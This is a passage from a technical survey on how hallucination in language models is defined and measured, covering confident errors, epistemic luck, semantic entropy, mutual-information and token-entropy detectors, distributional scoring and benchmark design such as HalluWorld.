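Reasoning before answering appears to increase this concentration. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights stayed the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, the probability rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The pattern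 also held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. But the models made fewer errors with reasoning on. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

Some apparent errors come from faults in the test. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran the same models on GPQA. In 50% of distinct cases, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one of them, and in 28% it was confidently wrong for all of them. A minority of the questions appeared to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

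A model that answers confidently may also express uncertainty under a different prompt. Kim and colleagues reworded trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. On 36% of these questions, the model gave a wrong answer without a hedge under every variant. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, while the share of questions with no correct answer and at least one expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The 4% is a strict count, since a single hedge was enough to move a question into the second group. It suggests that a model asserts a falsehood under every wording much less often than a single confident reply would imply.

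### Confident errors on facts the model has learned

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied confident errors that don't come from misconceptions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put the questions in two new settings, one where a child asks for help with a school project and one where two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test. They kept the cases where the greedy answer became wrong and measured the model's certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token.

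In 10% to 40% of these errors on facts the model had learned, its certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues left out cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer from the start, which is where the misconceptions would be. The confident errors were also more than noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the sets from the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

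The child's request contains no evidence about the answer, so it doesn't justify changing a right answer to a wrong one. Whether the wrong answer counts as a hallucination therefore depends on whose probabilities we use. The model's conditional distribution gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, but a reasonable reader of the same prompt would have no reason to prefer it.

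The Alice and Bob setting is less clear. In the prompt, Alice is smarter than Bob, most students get at most three of the four questions right, and Bob answers the questions. A wrong answer is a reasonable prediction of what Bob would write. A definition based on probability given the context could therefore not count that answer as a hallucination, even though the answer would mislead a user who wanted the fact.

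### Lucky truths

A correct guess at a stranger's birthday is a case of what philosophers call epistemic luck. In a standard example, someone looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Their belief is true, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge, because the clock would have shown the same time at any other hour.

A model that answers "1 January" whenever it doesn't know a birthday will give the same answer each time, and it will be right about everyone born that day. Repeating the question cannot show that these correct answers are lucky, so a tester has to change something that shouldn't affect the answer.

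*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* includes a small test of this kind, with 48 cases. Reordering the answer options on GPQA reduced a smaller model's accuracy from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Some of the correct answers seem to have depended on the right option's position, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence is only suggestive.

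Correct guesses can also distort tests of what a model knows. Kim and colleagues treat knowledge as accessible if any rewording of a question produces the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, ten independent coin tosses would produce the correct answer at least once 99.9% of the time. Ten random guesses at a birthday would succeed only 2.7% of the time. Their trivia questions are more like the birthday question, because the answers are hard to guess at random. But Gemma answered the typical question in their accessible group correctly under only 17% of rewordings, and Llama under 13%. A model guessing among a few plausible names could do as well.

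Some philosophers judge a statement by how it was produced instead of whether it is true. Leon Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?* summarises a 2024 paper in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that bullshit "need not be false". On this account, a birthday the model guesses correctly by luck is as faulty as a wrong one.

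"The capital of France is Paris" is also a hallucination under Furze's definition if the model produced it in the same way as a false sentence. Furze accepts this consequence, arguing that the model produces true and false sentences by the same operation on the same probabilities. The account therefore gives a reason to distrust answers that are true by luck, but no way to distinguish them from well-supported ones.

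Other philosophers object that a program without attitudes cannot be indifferent to anything. One proposed fix is to ask whether any part of the system checks a claim before a user sees it. A chatbot that looks up a birthday in a register would pass this test, while one that generates the same date from memory would fail. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by contrast, treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and proposes a Bullshit Index to measure their indifference to truth.

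There is some evidence that language models are not totally indifferent to truth. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, correct answers tended to have higher certainty than wrong ones on every measure, although many correct answers had low certainty. So a model's probabilities contain some information about truth, whether or not the model cares about it. Distribution-level definitions use this information, which is overlooked when models are called indifferent to truth.

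### Questions with several valid answers

A wide spread of answers to "Name any date in autumn" is not a fault. A fact check can allow for this spread if the answer key lists every acceptable answer. Liu and colleagues describe a fixed answer key as a special case of their definition, in which the truth function only checks whether an answer is in a set.

Lin and colleagues wrote several true and false reference answers for each question in TruthfulQA. In the multiple-choice version, a model's score is the total probability it gives the true answers divided by the total it gives all the listed answers. If it gives two true answers 0.3 each and a false one 0.4, it scores 0.6, even though the most probable answer is false. This score measures a distribution, but it depends on an output-level definition because someone has already fact-checked each reference answer.

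Answer keys are often open to dispute. An outside researcher who chose between one true and one false reference answer for 100 TruthfulQA questions disagreed with the key on 7 of them. Lin and colleagues suspected that haste caused some of the disagreement.

When a question is ambiguous, the hallucination rate can depend on the answer key. "What is the population of Georgia?" has one answer for the country, about 3.7 million, and another for the US state, about 11 million. Suppose a model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its hallucination rate is 50% if the answer key lists only the state's population, and zero if it lists both.

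The same choice arises with a distribution-level definition. If each mechanism contains one meaning of "Georgia", the posterior is split between two mechanisms and the PHR is 0.5. If a single mechanism allows both answers, the PHR is zero. The first treatment suits a user who had one Georgia in mind, and the second suits a request for any correct figure. The probabilities are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which treatment is right.

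An answer that states its interpretation, such as "The US state of Georgia has about 11 million people", is true whichever Georgia the user meant. It may be unhelpful, but the user can see why. Liu and colleagues would label an unclear claim as unknown or ambiguous, but a bare "11 million" becomes a clear claim once someone chooses an interpretation.

### Rare truths

Suppose a brain tumour is the cause of one in 1,000 headaches that users report (an invented figure). If a model answers "brain tumour" and happens to be right, the answer passes a fact check. It still counts as a hallucination under a posterior-based definition, because other causes were far more likely given the evidence.

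Even a perfect reasoner will miss some truths. A doctor who always named the most probable cause would still misdiagnose some patients, and one who diagnosed tumours at random would get some diagnoses right.

If the user adds a scan that clearly shows a tumour, the same answer becomes well supported. A model might still answer "migraine" because headaches and migraines appear together so often in its training data. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. One example describes a physicist who made major contributions but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because his name is so closely associated with special relativity.

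Hu and colleagues ran 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists on eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. When the models had to give only a name, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. A second test used 500 everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Because both tests were designed to provoke such errors, the rates are weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use.

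The answer "Einstein" is false and the prompt does not support it, so it counts as a hallucination under both a fact check and a definition based on the evidence. Only a definition based on the model's own probabilities would exclude it.

### False information in the context

A model can faithfully repeat a false statement from a document, or depart from the document and state something true. Output-level definitions settle such cases with a conflict policy, a rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Distribution-level definitions likewise need an assumption about how reliable the context is.

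Suppose a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. Before seeing it, a reader gives Paris a 99% probability of being the host and Cape Town 1%. If the reader trusts such documents to be right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule raises Cape Town's probability to only about 8%, so "Cape Town" is poorly supported. If the reader trusts them to be right 99.9% of the time, Cape Town's probability rises to about 91%, and "Paris" becomes the poorly supported answer even though Paris was the host.

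Worked examples in a prompt can also make the two definitions disagree. A prompt headed "Capitals" might pair France with Lyon and Spain with Barcelona, then ask for Italy. The examples suggest a pattern of naming a large city other than the capital, so "Milan" is probable and "Rome" is not. A fact check against the heading would instead accept "Rome" and reject "Milan". Neither definition shows whether the user made a mistake or wanted the pattern continued.

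Published hallucination rates sometimes combine the two standards, correctness and support. Furze reports a Stanford RegLab study that found specialised legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering, hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. By Furze's account, that rate includes answers with an error or a misgrounded citation. A lawyer may want both counted, but an answer that states the law correctly and cites the wrong case fails only the support standard.

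### Harm and luck

The best argument for fact checks is that falsehoods harm users however probable they are. In TruthfulQA, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Relying on this answer is just as dangerous when many websites repeat it. Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues point out that if an agent's picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button, the agent may correctly report that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still can't complete the task.

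The best argument for defining hallucination as a property of the conditional distribution is that a single graded answer cannot distinguish knowledge from luck. One model might give the correct birthday with probability 1 and another with probability 1/365. If both answer correctly, they get the same grade. But if 1,000 users ask each model for the birthday, the first will answer all of them correctly and the second only about three.

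Grading many sampled answers to each question removes much of this objection. The second model's error rate on that question is 364/365, and a fact checker can estimate it without any posterior. But this doesn't work with greedy decoding, or for the model that always answers "1 January", since every sample receives the same grade. Testing many people's birthdays would reveal that the model always gives the same date, though it wouldn't show which of its correct answers were lucky.

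### Using an ideal reasoner's posterior

Defenders of distribution-level definitions can answer the objection about harm by changing whose posterior counts. Instead of the model's own, they can use that of an ideal reasoner, who gives each answer exactly the probability that the evidence warrants. Hu and colleagues define an inference loss of this kind for a prompt z:

ℓ(z) = ‖P(· | z) − P*(· | z)‖_TV

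P is the model's distribution and P* is the ideal reasoner's. The subscript TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of answers. If P* gives Fermi a probability of 0.99, P gives him 0.40, and both give the rest to Einstein, the loss is 0.59.

This standard corrects the verdict on some confident falsehoods. An ideal reasoner would not change an answer because a child had asked the question, and would not choose Einstein after reading that he was ruled out. For misconceptions, the result depends on the available evidence. Hundreds of websites say that the actor born on 21 May was born on 12 May. If they all copied one page, an ideal reasoner treats them as a single source. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time and otherwise gives a random wrong date. If the training texts also include two independent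 registers with the correct date, the evidence favours 21 May by more than 3,000 to 1. If they contain only the misprint, the ideal reasoner gives 12 May a probability of 90%, and the answer is false but well supported.

Giving the ideal reasoner complete evidence, including the birth certificate, removes this last disagreement. But then the lucky guess no longer counts as a hallucination, because that evidence supports the correct date.

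| Answer | Model's own probabilities | Ideal reasoner with the training texts | Ideal reasoner with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident wrong answer to the child | Accepted | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "12 May", with both registers in the texts | Accepted | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "12 May", with only the misprint in the texts | Accepted | Accepted | Hallucination |
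| A correct birthday guessed from 365 dates | Hallucination | Hallucination | Accepted |

For questions with one answer, the verdicts in the last column match those of a fact check. Whichever evidence is chosen, the surviving misprint and the lucky guess cannot both count as hallucinations. An evaluator who wants to catch both has to check whether the answer is true and whether the model had grounds for it.

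Hu and colleagues' inference loss also differs from the PHR because it detects only bad reasoning. If a model doesn't know a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the days of the year, its PHR is 99.7%, but its inference loss is zero because an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would do the same.

The main difficulty is that P* is rarely available. Filbry and colleagues could calculate an exact posterior in ProteinWorld because they had invented the world and its rules. Hu and colleagues avoided the calculation by adding a decisive fact to each description of a scientist, which made the right answer obvious. They counted wrong answers, as a fact checker would. They also proved that a frequent association can outweigh the correct one, but the proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. It therefore explains what happens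 when a model ignores the decisive fact, but not how often this happens.

To calculate a posterior for an ordinary question, an evaluator would need the training texts, a prior, an estimate of each source's reliability and a record of which sources copied which. AI companies seldom publish their training data, and the other inputs require judgement. Two evaluators who disagree about whether the websites copied one another could calculate different posteriors from the same texts, and only one of them would call "12 May" a hallucination.

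## Measuring hallucination by asking the same question many times

Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question many times, whereas an ideal reasoner's posterior is rarely available. The share of answers with a given meaning estimates the probability that the model's conditional distribution assigns to that meaning. This requires no answer key, but you can't tell from the shares which answer is true.

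Suppose ten answers to a question about someone's birthday contain "3 July" seven times and "9 May" three times. A person has only one birthday, so at least three of the answers are wrong. More generally, when a question has exactly one right answer, the error rate is at least 1 minus the probability of the most common answer. Without an answer key, an evaluator can't tell whether the error rate in this sample is 30% (if the birthday is 3 July), 70% (if it is 9 May) or 100% (if it is any other date). If all ten answers agree, the lower bound is zero, but they may still all be wrong. If a question has several right answers, as "Name any date in autumn" does, even ten different answers may all be right.

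### Semantic entropy

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested an early version of this idea. It measured the entropy of a model's exact token sequences, on the reasoning that a model should repeat an answer it knows and vary an answer it is making up. Entropy predicted errors to some extent. On HumanEval, a programming test, it became less predictive as models grew, because larger models could write many different correct programs. The paper concluded that the measure was not robust.

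Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning before computing the entropy. They aimed to detect errors they call confabulations, which are claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They treat misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning as separate problems.

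The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1 and with some truncation of improbable tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model judges whether one answer entails a second and whether the second entails the first. If both hold, the two answers go into the same group. The judgement takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as answers to "What is the capital of France?"
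3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and compute their entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) × ln P(c | x)

Here x is the prompt and c is a group of answers with the same meaning. In the standard version, P(c | x) comes from token probabilities, averaged over the length of each answer so that long answers don't automatically look improbable. A discrete version uses only the share of samples in each group. With ten samples, it gives these results:

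| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Split 7 to 3 | −0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 | 0.61 nats |
| All differ | −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 | 2.30 nats |

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five sets of questions. They reported AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy without grouping averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. The test counted every kind of error, including consistent ones that semantic entropy cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard their result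 as a lower bound on its ability to detect confabulations.

They also applied the discrete version to GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. Two good biographies may cover different parts of a life, so comparing them whole would exaggerate disagreement. They therefore split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then compared each claim with three new answers to each of its questions. Semantic entropy again detected errors better than the baselines, but checking the 150 claims required at least 450 extra answers.

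### When do two answers mean the same thing?

Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. If three of ten answers give only the year and the rest give the full date, the entropy is 0.61 nats, the same as if the answers had split seven to three between two contradictory birthdays.

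*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) identifies this as a general failure with nested answers, such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". Accepting entailment in only one direction would create another problem, because "in 1998" would then match both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other.

Grouping also becomes less useful as answers get longer. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of groups. If every answer forms its own group, discrete semantic entropy has the same value for every question and can't distinguish good answers from bad.

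Whether the measure works can depend on how answers are grouped. A good uncertainty measure for code should correlate negatively with the share of tests that a model's programs pass. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025), the original text-based method had almost no correlation (−0.04) for GPT-3.5 on easy problems. Grouping programs by whether they behaved the same way gave a correlation of −0.56.

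### Agreement on falsehoods and disagreement among truths

Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same false answer every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed. *Position*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty measures, argues that most such methods are a form of clustering and measure only whether a model's answers agree with one another. That is a fair description of semantic entropy, but agreement can still be useful evidence of correctness when most of a model's errors vary between samples.

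The opposite failure occurs when a question has several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that uncertainty measures performed well on unambiguous questions but near chance on ambiguous ones.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared such cases using 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer. Another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third had so much context removed that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. The study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, scoring each measure by how much it helped to reject bad answers. A score of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 is perfect.

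Averaged over the models, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on those with several right answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.74 on the first type and 0.24 on the second, although the model answered both about equally well. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the score was slightly higher on the second type, at 0.64 compared with 0.61. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a larger one knows several and varies them. If so, semantic entropy becomes less reliable on questions with several right answers as models learn more of those answers.

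Ambiguous questions caused the reverse error. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. They usually chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty looked low. Semantic entropy scored 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

One way to measure ambiguity is to clarify a question in different ways and compare the answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) warns that the model's ignorance can distort this comparison, a problem it calls "epistemic leakage". If a model doesn't know the population of either the country Georgia or the US state, its guesses will vary for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity. The paper proposes measuring uncertainty over interpretations of the question without using answers.

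### Putting earlier answers back into the prompt

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues tried to separate missing knowledge from multiple valid answers. As Sharma and David describe the method, it samples several answers, adds each to the original prompt and asks again. If a model knows several valid answers, seeing one of them should make little difference. If it is guessing, the added answer may influence the next one. The method measures this dependence with mutual information:

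I = Σ_{i,t} μ(i, t) × ln [μ(i, t) / μ⊗(i, t)]

The first answer belongs to group i and the second to group t. The model gives group i first with probability μ(i), and then group t with probability μ(t | i). The terms of the formula are

μ(i, t) = μ(i) × μ(t | i)

μ⊗(i, t) = μ(i) × Σ_j μ(j) × μ(t | j)

The first is the probability of the pair, and the second is what that probability would be if the two answers were independent. Sharma and David's version of the formula allows for small constants that prevent division by zero.

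Suppose a model names the Royalists with probability 0.7 and the Parliamentarians with probability 0.3, regardless of which answer is already in the prompt. The semantic entropy is 0.61, but the mutual information is zero. Now suppose a model guesses between two birthdays with the same probabilities, but always repeats a date that is already in the prompt. The mutual information is then 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.49) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.09) = 0.61, which equals the semantic entropy, so under this method all the uncertainty counts as missing knowledge.

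This interpretation depends on how the added answer changes the model's output. If the model has learned both factions and always names the one missing from the prompt, the second answer again depends completely on the first. The mutual information is then 0.61, even though the model isn't missing either fact. The method also fails to detect a falsehood that the model gives with probability 1, because the answer never varies and the mutual information is zero.

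On easy programming problems, Sharma and David found that mutual information correlated less strongly with correctness (−0.22) than semantic entropy did (−0.56). They suggest that the problems were too clearly specified for the separation to help. However, their entropy score differs from Farquhar and colleagues'. It adds up the logarithms of the group probabilities without weighting them, so rare groups matter much more. In one of their examples, three programs have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, and the score is about 7.4, whereas the standard formula gives about 0.005 nats. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how mutual information would compare with ordinary semantic entropy, especially on questions with several answers.

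### Scoring single answers and rewording questions

Semantic entropy gives one score to a prompt, so both "3 July" and "9 May" receive 0.61 in a 7-to-3 split. Self-consistency detectors instead score each answer by its agreement with the other samples. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, for example, estimates a probability for each token in an answer from how often it appears in all the samples:

p(token) = (count + 1) / (total tokens + distinct tokens)

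It then adds the probabilities of tokens with very similar meanings, and treats improbable tokens as a sign of hallucination. If ten one-word answers contain "July" seven times and "May" three times, the probabilities are 8/12 and 4/12. "May" is therefore more likely to be flagged, even if it is correct. These detectors label a single output, as a fact check does, but the label depends on what else the model tends to answer.

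Repeating the same prompt can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers "3 July" to one wording of a question and always answers "9 May" to another. Semantic entropy is zero for each wording. If we pool equal numbers of answers from both, it is 0.69 nats, and at least half of the pooled answers must be wrong.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call variation across prompts "prompt multiplicity". They found inconsistency of over 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucinations. They argue that correctness alone does not distinguish the harms hallucinations cause. For instance, a medical falsehood that a model repeats across prompts could mislead every user in the same way, while one that appears only under some prompts gives users conflicting advice.

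*Inv-Entropy* (2025) also uses altered questions, but reverses the usual calculation by estimating the distribution of questions given an answer, on the grounds that quite different questions can produce similar answers. As with all such tests, the results depend on how the questions are altered, because a different answer may be correct if a rewording changes the question's meaning.

### Token entropies within one answer

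Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, avoid repeated sampling. At each step of a single answer, they calculate the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. They compare these entropies with a reference distribution from answers that a judge has accepted. Let F₀(z) be the share of reference tokens with entropy of at most z. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is

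CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

If an answer's mean entropy exceeds 70% of the reference values and its maximum exceeds 99%, the score is √(0.7 × 0.99), or 0.83. A high score suggests hallucination. The maximum can matter when one uncertain token, such as the month in a date, determines whether a long sentence is true. A second version builds the reference from all answers, without a judge, and works about as well if hallucinations are rare.

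Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. Their method performed statistically on par with semantic entropy and the other leading methods that require several samples. Its advantage over simpler token measures was small, and on GPT-4o-mini, perplexity, which depends only on the average log-probability of the tokens, did better on three of the eight sets. Villani and colleagues also used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score, so the method could perform worse on new answers.

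Their results for semantic entropy are much lower than the original ones. Its AUROC on GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, depending on the questions. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.56, while average token entropy scored 0.62. By contrast, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) reported in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* that their own variant of semantic entropy scored 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for token entropy. No ranking of these methods seems to hold across models and test procedures.

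Token entropies have the same main weaknesses as repeated answers. They are low when the model has firmly learned a falsehood, and high when many continuations are acceptable, as with "Name any date in autumn". Villani and colleagues say their test has little power for answers shorter than ten tokens, which would include most birthdays.

### Scoring the whole distribution against a key

An answer key makes it possible to detect consistent errors, and an evaluator can still take the rest of the distribution into account. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a Distributional Correctness Score (DCS):

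DCS = (p_correct − p_wrong) × (1 − p_IDK)

The three probabilities are those of the correct answer, all wrong answers together, and "I don't know" (IDK). In Burns's main example, two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.40. The first gives wrong options 0.59 and IDK 0.01, and scores −0.188. The second gives wrong options 0.21 and IDK 0.39, and scores +0.116. A test that checks only the most probable option would give both models full marks. The score also distinguishes a lucky guess from knowledge, giving −0.465 to a model that puts 0.26 on the correct option and 0.73 on wrong ones.

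Burns applied the score to six models, none much larger than eight billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average. The best average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which it chose the correct option 68% of the time. A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a model usually chooses wrong answers. With four options, a model can give the correct one a probability of 0.45, spread the other 0.55 over the rest and score −0.10.

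The score can reward overconfidence. Suppose a model is rightly 60% sure of answer A and 40% sure of B. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.2 when A is correct and −0.2 when B is, for an average of 0.04. If it puts all its probability on A, it scores 1 or −1 and averages 0.2. Burns acknowledges that the score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. It is meant to reward abstention over confident errors, not calibration, so it shouldn't replace a direct test of calibration.

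### How many samples are enough?

A hallucination rate from a few answers is very imprecise. The table below assumes independent samples from an unchanged distribution.

| | 5 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error when the true rate is 30% | 20 percentage points | 14 points | 5 points |
| Chance that all samples agree when the true split is 70 to 30 | 17% | 3% | Almost 0 |
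| Highest true rate compatible with no observed errors (95% confidence) | 45% | 26% | 3% |
| Highest possible discrete semantic entropy | 1.61 nats | 2.30 nats | 4.61 nats |

The first and third rows require an answer key. With only 24 samples, the 25% rate that Jesson and colleagues found on the canoeing story has a 95% interval of about 12% to 45%. Small samples also limit the entropy that can be measured, as the last row shows. An even spread over 365 birthdays has an entropy of 5.90 nats, but the entropy measured from ten samples can't exceed 2.30.

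Asking more questions usually gives a better estimate of the average error rate over a whole test than repeating the same questions. One answer to each of 1,000 randomly chosen questions estimates a 30% error rate with a standard error of 1.4 points. Ten answers to each of 100 questions also make 1,000 answers, but if the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, the repeats add no information and the standard error is 4.6 points. Repeats are useful for finding questions whose answers vary.

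Drawing more samples doesn't remove the effect of the sampling settings. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.43 nats. At 0.1 the entropy is about 0.002 nats. Nucleus truncation can also lower the entropy. For example, a threshold of 0.9 removes the second of two answers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details, but an entropy measured at one setting still isn't directly comparable with one measured at another.

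The methods also require different data:

| Method | Answer key | Token probabilities | Model outputs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading one answer | Yes | No | 1 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | No | No | About 10, plus comparisons |
| Mutual information | No | Yes, as published | Several, plus follow-ups |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | Only for the judged reference | Yes | 1 |
| Distributional Correctness Score | Yes | Yes, as published | None, if the options are listed |

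Computing semantic entropy for ten answers that all differ takes 45 pairwise comparisons, most of which may need a check in both directions. Grading one answer takes much less work once an answer key exists, but somebody has to write the key, and there usually isn't one for a new question from a user.

### Hidden probabilities and reasoning models

Discrete semantic entropy works even when a company doesn't let users see token probabilities, and in Farquhar and colleagues' tests it performed about as well as the standard version. Sharma and David likewise found little loss when they gave every sampled program equal weight, with a correlation of −0.51 instead of −0.56.

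An evaluator could also estimate Burns's score by grading repeated answers. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, 21 are wrong and 39 are "I don't know", the estimate is 0.19 × 0.61, or 0.116. Mutual information is harder to estimate by counting because each first answer requires its own set of follow-ups. Ten first answers with ten follow-ups each make 110 outputs for one question. The Calibrated Entropy Score can't be calculated without token probabilities.

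There is less evidence from recent reasoning models. *Why Don't You Know?* reports a limited test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which hide their token probabilities, using measures that require only the text of the answers. As on older models, these measures lost accuracy when questions were ambiguous or had several right answers. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match, which suggests that any measure based on disagreement will miss more of the errors that remain.

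Reasoning may also make token entropies misleading. If a model guesses "3 July" while reasoning and then copies it into the final answer, the answer's tokens can have almost no entropy. The uncertainty was in the reasoning, so a detector would have to examine that text or run the whole process again from the original question.

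## How the definition changes the design and scoring of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring a model's answers. An output-level definition requires a reference world and an answer key. A distribution-level definition requires a known mechanism, or at least precisely stated evidence, and many model answers to each question.

The choice of definition can change which model scores higher. Suppose a model is told that someone drew a card at random from a box of seven red and three blue cards, and is then asked for the card's colour. An accuracy test compares the answer with the colour of the card drawn. A test of unsupported claims counts either colour as a hallucination, because the prompt doesn't establish which was drawn. A distributional test compares the model's probabilities for red and blue with 0.7 and 0.3, for instance using total variation distance,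 as Hu and colleagues did.

| What the model does | Expected accuracy | Unsupported claims | Distance from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "red" | 70% | 100% | 0.3 |
| Answers "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30% | 58% | 100% | 0 |
| Always answers "can't tell" | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Each model scores best on only one of the three measures. The distance in the last row is 1 because the evidence assigns probability only to the two colours, not to "can't tell".

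The best possible score also depends on the definition. A perfect model makes no errors when graded against a complete answer key, but under Jesson and colleagues' definition, even a perfect predictor can have a high hallucination rate when the prompt contains little evidence. A rate of 45% is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer also publishes an ideal predictor's rate on the same prompts. Researchers can calculate the ideal rate for invented tasks but rarely for questions about the real world, which is probably the main reason the best-known benchmarks grade answers against a key.

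### A world with a complete answer key

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turns its unified definition into a benchmark. The three settings are gridworlds (simple game maps divided into squares), chess, and a Linux terminal where an AI agent types commands to complete software tasks. In each setting, a computer holds the complete reference world, so in principle no human has to label anything.

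| | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference world | Positions of objects and doors, and rules for fire, flooding and movement | The position, the moves so far and the rules of chess | The computer's files and processes |
| What the model sees | A list of objects, a map drawn in text, or both with earlier observations | A board drawn in text, or only a list of moves | Up to 60,000 characters of commands and output |
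| Number of questions | 839 | 350 | 529 |
| GPT-5.5's hallucination rate | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

Separating the reference world from the view lets a designer change one while holding the other fixed. In the gridworlds, GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate was 18.8% with a list of objects and 39.5% with a map drawn in text. When a notice board contradicts what the agent has seen, Liu and colleagues' conflict policy gives precedence to the agent's own observations, but models often followed the notice board. In chess, adding a second description of the board with two pieces swapped raised GPT-5.5's rate from 0.3% to 4.0%.

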